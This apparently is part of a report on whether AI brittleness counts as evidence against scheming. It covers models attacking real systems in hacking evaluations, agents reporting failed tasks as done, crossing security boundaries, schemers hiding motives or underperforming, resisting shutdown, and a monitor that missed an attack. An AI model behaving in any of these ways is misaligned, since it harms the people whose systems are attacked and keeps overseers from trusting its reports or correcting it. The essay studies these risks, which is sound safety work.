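Summerfield and colleagues also warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a literal record of its thoughts. Anthropic made this mistake, in the models' favour, in its first account of three of the incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, attributed them mainly to operational failures and the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied only on what the models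 said to make such strong claims about what they believed.

It would be just as hasty to infer that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth during the incident. Copies of the model recognised 79% of the evidence as real, but this shows only that it can classify such evidence when asked. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point about models that can tell test transcripts from real conversations. A program that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs can't necessarily tell whether its own computer is indoors.

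The behaviour can be harmful even when it is unclear what the model believes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

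### A mixture of motivations and heuristics

Models can misbehave consistently without having one hidden goal. In April 2026, before these incidents became public, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave such an account in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early, and they sometimes cheated. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, got errors showing that the setup had failed, and reported that the task was done. It mentioned the failure only when Greenblatt asked.

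Greenblatt tentatively calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models try to look as if they have done well. But Greenblatt thinks most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of motivations and heuristics that each earned good scores in training. On this account, the models have no coherent misaligned goal and are not deliberately sabotaging the work. The likely cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, where work that merely looks good can score highly.

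The same tendency might explain why some agents give up too soon and others don't stop when they should, since an agent can pass off an unfinished research project as complete but can't pretend to have found the flag in a capture-the-flag challenge. Greenblatt suspects that "overeagerness", in which models cross security boundaries to complete a task, has a related cause.

Greenblatt still considers the problem serious, so one can accept that models run on heuristics without thinking they are safe. Developers hope to hand much of AI safety research to AI systems, and this research is especially hard to check. Models that produce poor work and make it look good could slow the research down while appearing to speed it up. Using other models as reviewers helps, but misleading write-ups sometimes fool the reviewers. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor similarly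 accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and missed the attack.

More capable models might also pursue apparent success over longer periods and on a larger scale, until taking control became the most reliable way to achieve it. Training could also produce schemers indirectly. If training rewards cheating, but developers keep only the models that behave well in use, they will favour models that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. Schemers fit that description, although Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model do too.

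This account rests largely on one person's experience with unusually hard tasks, so the caution about anecdotes applies here too. Greenblatt acknowledges that some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected similar ones to persist in work on which even human experts often disagree.

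## What brittle performance can show about goals

Most of the brittleness studies measured whether a model got the right answer, which is weak evidence of what it is trying to achieve. A test gives better evidence about a goal when researchers change which outcome the task would serve and the model is able to do the task either way.

The table sorts some of the earlier cases on this basis. Ability is whether a system can do a task, consistency is whether it behaves the same way each time, and aim is which outcome it works towards.

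| Case | What the researchers varied | What changed | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 adding two-digit numbers | The number base | Accuracy fell from 100% in base 10 to 23.4% in base 9 | Ability |
| o1-preview decoding ciphers | The probability of the answer | Accuracy ranged from 92% down to 47% | Ability |
| o1 solving famous puzzles | A few words, to make the answer obvious | Accuracy fell from 87% to 60% | Ability |
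| GPT-5 recalling facts | The wording, chosen to cause errors | It failed on 9.9% of paraphrases | Consistency |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on easy questions | The number of tries and the details | 97.8% on one try, 92.4% when every answer had to be right | Consistency |
| Models building block towers | Whether measuring was the whole task or a part of it | They measured less when it was only a part | Ability or aim |
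| Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranking outcomes | The writing task around the question | 70% of outcomes changed rank | Aim, as stated |
| GPT-5 mini writing code | Which value its rule favoured | It broke a rule against a security check but almost never a rule requiring one | Aim |
| Claude Opus 4.6 estimating giraffe spots | Which answers would help a good cause | About 90% of estimates favoured the good cause | Aim |
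| Claude Opus 4.7 in a hacking exercise | Whether a notice on the company's system prohibited access | Replays with any action against the company fell from 69% to 23% | Aim |

The block towers are the hardest case to classify because the models may have put in less effort or may also have been trying to keep their answers short.

### Heuristics behind correct answers

Step 2 of the argument from brittleness is that models succeed on familiar tasks by using heuristics tied to common inputs. But an unreliable general method could produce many of the same failures, and seems to have done so in the small model that needed many attempts at its base-7 additions.

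Researchers have traced some errors to their source, such as when a model answered an altered puzzle by copying the solution to the original. These errors support step 2, which is right about many answers. But step 2 is too strong as a description of a whole model, because the same model can recite one answer and work out the next.

Minds with goals also rely on heuristics, as Carlsmith discusses in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether training will produce schemers. Some writers call a system "sphex-ish", after a wasp that repeats a fixed routine, if it appears to pursue a goal but actually follows brittle rules that stop serving the goal when the inputs change slightly. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do almost any task described to them, but they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without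 deciding to.

Heuristics can work better than explicit reasoning. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would fail in another market. Carlsmith therefore thinks that even somewhat superhuman AIs will plausibly keep some brittle heuristics, and that such AIs could still seek power, as humans do.

### Robust skills and robust goals

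Step 3 is the claim that a system made of heuristics has no stable goal. It conflates two kinds of failure that Mikulik (2019) separates in *2-D Robustness*. In a new situation, a system may break down and achieve nothing in particular, or it may keep its skills and use them to achieve something its trainers did not want. Mikulik therefore gives robustness two axes, capabilities and alignment with the trainers' objective, and a score in base 9 measures only capabilities.

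On this view, more robustness isn't always better. Mikulik points out that if a system has the wrong objective, we might prefer it to get confused in new situations, because a competent system could hinder attempts to shut it down.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this combination of robust skill and a wrong target in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

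During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. The researchers made the end wall permeable to find out more precisely what the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the agent's critic, the component that estimated future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent therefore moved steadily in one direction even though its parts had learned different targets.

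A success rate alone would not have revealed this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a rerun of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only show that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the 59.13% might suggest that the agent usually went for the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

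Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a maze game that rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

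These agents count against step 3 because they show that a system can run on simple rules and still head reliably for one outcome. "Go right" is a very simple heuristic, yet it kept the agent heading for one place across randomly generated levels. A defender of step 3 can fairly reply that this is a habit that would mean nothing outside the game, since a stable goal has to hold across contexts and this agent encountered only one.

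### Telling a goal from a memorized route

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of a path τ through an environment. One is an "agent", which tries to achieve some goal, and the other is a "device", which simply carries out a policy without optimizing for anything. The system is pursuing the wrong goal if its reward is low and, on average over its paths:

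p<sub>agent</sub>(τ) > p<sub>device</sub>(τ)

The researchers tried this on example paths through a small grid:

1. In the familiar grid, the system goes straight to the goal. The test gives a 99.99% probability that it is an agent.
2. The researchers move the goal, and the system goes just as efficiently to the old location. The probability is still 99.99%, so the test recognises a goal even though it is the wrong one.
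3. They move the starting point instead, and a system that has only memorized the original route gets stuck. The probability falls to 6.7%.

The memorized route is the strongest example for the argument from brittleness. The system seemed to be pursuing a goal in the familiar grid, until a change of starting point showed that it was following a memorized route. That change tested goal pursuit itself, because the system had to reach the same place from somewhere new. Base-9 addition does not test this. Among the earlier cases, the closest comparison is the small reasoning model that crossed grids about equally well after researchers rotated them or swapped the start and the goal.

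Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so nobody can simply run it on a language model. Behaviour alone may not identify a system's goal either, because, as a commenter on *2-D Robustness* notes, we can always redescribe a clumsy planner as a perfect planner with a strange goal. The commenter answers that researchers can usually learn more by retraining a model or changing its prompt. For instance, GPT-4 did far better in base 9 after seeing worked examples, which suggests that it had lacked skill rather than aimed at wrong answers.

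### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope would deny that the coin agent has a true goal underneath its behaviour. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they call this position goal reductionism and contrast it with goal realism, the view that an AI's goal comes before its behaviour and explains it.

They argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may not describe what the whole system pursues. Their example is a hospital planner that works as follows:

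1. A language model proposes a number of plans for an operation.
2. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

If the planner considers vastly more plans, Belrose and Pope expect it to find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to find a ruthless way to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Blackmail is not among the features of safe plans that the classifier learned to recognise from old records.

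Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at small black dots, which are usually flies, and the puzzle is whether it is aiming at flies or at dots. They say the question has no exact answer, and that natural selection required only that frogs behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

The coin agent shows the limits of that answer. In training, "coin" and "right-hand end" were as hard to tell apart as flies and dots are in a pond, but the difference mattered once the researchers moved the coin. A reductionist can accept this, because the difference appeared in behaviour. Still, good behaviour in familiar situations does not show what a system will pursue in new ones.

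A goal realist can also reply that some goals do explain behaviour. If a woman books a train because she plans to visit her sister, and the train is cancelled, we can predict from her plan that she will look for a bus, even before she has done anything about one. We could make similar predictions about an AI that represented its plans explicitly and acted on them.

Reductionism does not establish step 3. Belrose and Pope accept that we can usefully describe an AI as pursuing a goal if it learned from examples of goal pursuit. If such a description kept predicting what the AI did across contexts and obstacles, the AI would have a stable goal in the sense used here, whether or not reductionism is true. Belrose later explained that the argument against goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accepted reasoning that treats all possible goals as equally likely.

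The coin experiment also came up in the discussion of their essay. Langosco and colleagues had found that the agent went for the coin far more reliably if 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. One commenter took the 2% result as evidence that training often produces the intended goal, since countless stranger policies would also have fitted those few levels. Another had argued that a schemer with any goal would pass such training, because giving the right answers would serve that goal, but added that such scheming is far beyond an agent that plays CoinRun.

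### How much coherence scheming needs

Step 4 is that scheming needs a stable, long-term goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* supports this and adds that a schemer must believe that scoring well in training will later bring more power to itself or to other AIs.

Carlsmith thinks that scheming may take more goal-directedness than honest good behaviour does. A helpful assistant can earn much of its reward through the right habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so serves its goals. It must also be ready to stop when the time comes, so its habits cannot be completely fixed. Carlsmith's example is AlphaStar, an AI that adapts flexibly enough to win at the strategy game StarCraft but would have to be far more goal-directed to win as part of a long-term plan to gain power.

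This supports the sceptic, because a model could be very capable at its work and still fall short of what scheming requires. But real motives are mixed. An employee may want good performance reviews partly because they enjoy praise and partly to keep their salary. Carlsmith asks whether a model is "enough of a schemer" to be dangerous, for instance by hiding its motives in tests, deliberately underperforming or helping a later takeover. A model with mixed motives might do some of these things and not others.

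Mixed motives can also make scheming harder. Carlsmith imagines two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If a model's skills and values are similarly entangled, a schemer may score lower in training than a model whose values favor the task, and training would tend to remove the scheming. But people can perform well without sharing the goals of their work, as many who work purely for money do, and as spies do when they serve governments they despise.

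A tangle of heuristics might also become more coherent through reflection. Some people think about their conflicting impulses and decide that they really want to benefit the distant future. An AI could do the same, but Carlsmith doubts that we should expect it, since many people never reflect in this way and those who do often still choose short-term goals. Carlsmith thinks longer tasks are a more likely source of trouble. An AI that trains on month-long projects gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, and its goals may come to extend beyond the month.

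### How far brittleness should move an estimate

Step 5 concludes that scheming is unlikely. How much brittleness adds to that conclusion depends on how often systems with stable goals are brittle too. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have stable goals. Bayes' rule then works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. A model without stable goals has a 0.95 chance of being brittle. A model with them has a 0.80 chance.
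2. The model turns out to be brittle. Before the test, the chance that it would be brittle and have no stable goals was 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The chance that it would be brittle and have them was 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40.
3. The probability that it has no stable goals is now 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40), or 54%.
4. Suppose instead that the model is not brittle. The two chances are then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the probability that it has no stable goals falls to 0.025 / 0.125, or 20%.

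Finding brittleness raises the probability by 4 points, while finding none lowers it by 30. The effects are unequal because brittleness was likely either way, so finding it is only weak evidence. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Chance of brittleness without stable goals | Chance of brittleness with stable goals | Probability of no stable goals if the model is brittle | Probability of no stable goals if it is not |
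|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |

Brittleness is strong evidence against stable goals only if systems with such goals are rarely brittle, as in the middle row. Under that assumption, a model that isn't brittle almost certainly has stable goals. Anyone reassured by brittleness would therefore have to give up that reassurance as models become less brittle, and their view would have to change more if brittleness had reassured them strongly.

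Nobody has measured these probabilities, but two examples suggest that systems with goals are often brittle. People have lasting goals, yet the adults in the riddle experiment got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong. Claude Mythos 5 pursued its assigned target for hours while badly misjudging where it was.

Recent models handle typing errors and rewording much better than older ones did, but they still fail altered riddles when they answer without reasoning first. Developers may have trained models on the best-known failures, which would make success on those tasks weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

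Brittleness may be more useful as evidence about whether a schemer would succeed. A schemer has to behave well throughout training and testing. If it has a 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, it will get through 500 independent tests only about 0.7% of the time. With a 0.01% chance per test, it will get through about 95% of the time. Developers benefit from these slips only if they recognise them, and a slip can look like an ordinary mistake. This protection also weakens as models become more reliable.

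### Long tasks and goal-like behaviour

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that skill at long tasks goes along with having goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he replies to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. He answers that AI was also still bad at long projects, such as large, novel feats of engineering, and that the two observations are more or less the same fact.

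Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which concerns what a system does and not what it feels. A blender doesn't want to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as if it did. The argument then goes like this:

1. A long task in the real world brings obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system that wanders off towards a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach the one it started with.
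3. So a system that succeeds must keep turning back towards some target, which is what wanting means here.

The target may not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people came to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. Soares worries that a system good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

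Critics reply that skill can grow without a single overarching goal. If a system is good at answering "What would achieve X?", it may be equally good at answering the same question about Y. It will find ways around obstacles in both cases, but the user chooses the target in the prompt. Such a system wants things in Soares's sense during a task, but it has no aim to carry into the next conversation and hide from its developers.

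The hacking incidents of 2026 fit parts of both views. The models looked for new routes when something blocked them, as Soares would expect, but their target came from the prompt. In the replays, a notice on the company's system made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to act against the company, and a note telling the model directly that access was prohibited stopped it every time. A system that put its target above everything else would have kept going despite these warnings.

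This dispute creates a dilemma for the argument from brittleness. Inferring a lack of goals from a lack of skill assumes a link between the two, much like the one Soares describes. If the link is strong, the same reasoning implies that models that complete long tasks reliably will probably have goals. If skill can grow without goals, as the critics say, then a lack of skill is not much evidence of a lack of goals (the bottom row of the table).

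A later review of the post describes three ways disaster could be avoided even if Soares is right. An AI might want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity. Its wants might take a form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people could decide not to build AIs that pursue long projects on their own, despite the commercial pressure to build them.

### Reasons that do not depend on brittleness

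Some reasons to expect less scheming would still hold if models stopped making brittle mistakes. For example, the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 has shown no sign, in ordinary training, of a plan to score well now in order to protect a goal for later. This is true even of R1-Zero, a version that was not trained to make its reasoning look harmless.

The way developers train these models may explain this. A reasoning model learns most of what it knows from pre-training on human text, and reinforcement learning adds comparatively little, so its reasoning tends to stay close to how people write out a problem. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer the user sees, so training a model to give decent answers probably also affects how it reasons. During reinforcement learning, the model then mostly learns methods for particular tasks, such as algebra. Guessing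 how the developers will grade an answer is difficult, and a model often gains more by getting better at the task.

This argument lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it. One researcher who made it in 2025 lowered an earlier estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. Critics respond that one OpenAI model, late in its reinforcement learning, reasoned at great length about what its graders would reward. They suspect that models do not scheme yet because developers have seldom trained them on tasks long enough to produce long-range goals. If so, the argument could weaken as training tasks get longer, just as the argument from brittleness weakens as models become more reliable.

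Belrose and Pope offer a different reason. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input does, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle cue that it could escape. The brittleness studies give this argument mixed support. When a model gives the old answer to an altered riddle, its output changes too little, as Belrose and Pope would predict. But models also change their answers when a question is only reworded, which is more sensitivity than the argument predicts.

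They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith puts it at about 25%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Carlsmith assumes that training has already produced a model that coherently pursues goals and understands its own situation, which contradicts step 3. Someone who accepted the 25% but saw only a 10% chance of getting such a model would put the overall risk from this source at 2.5%.
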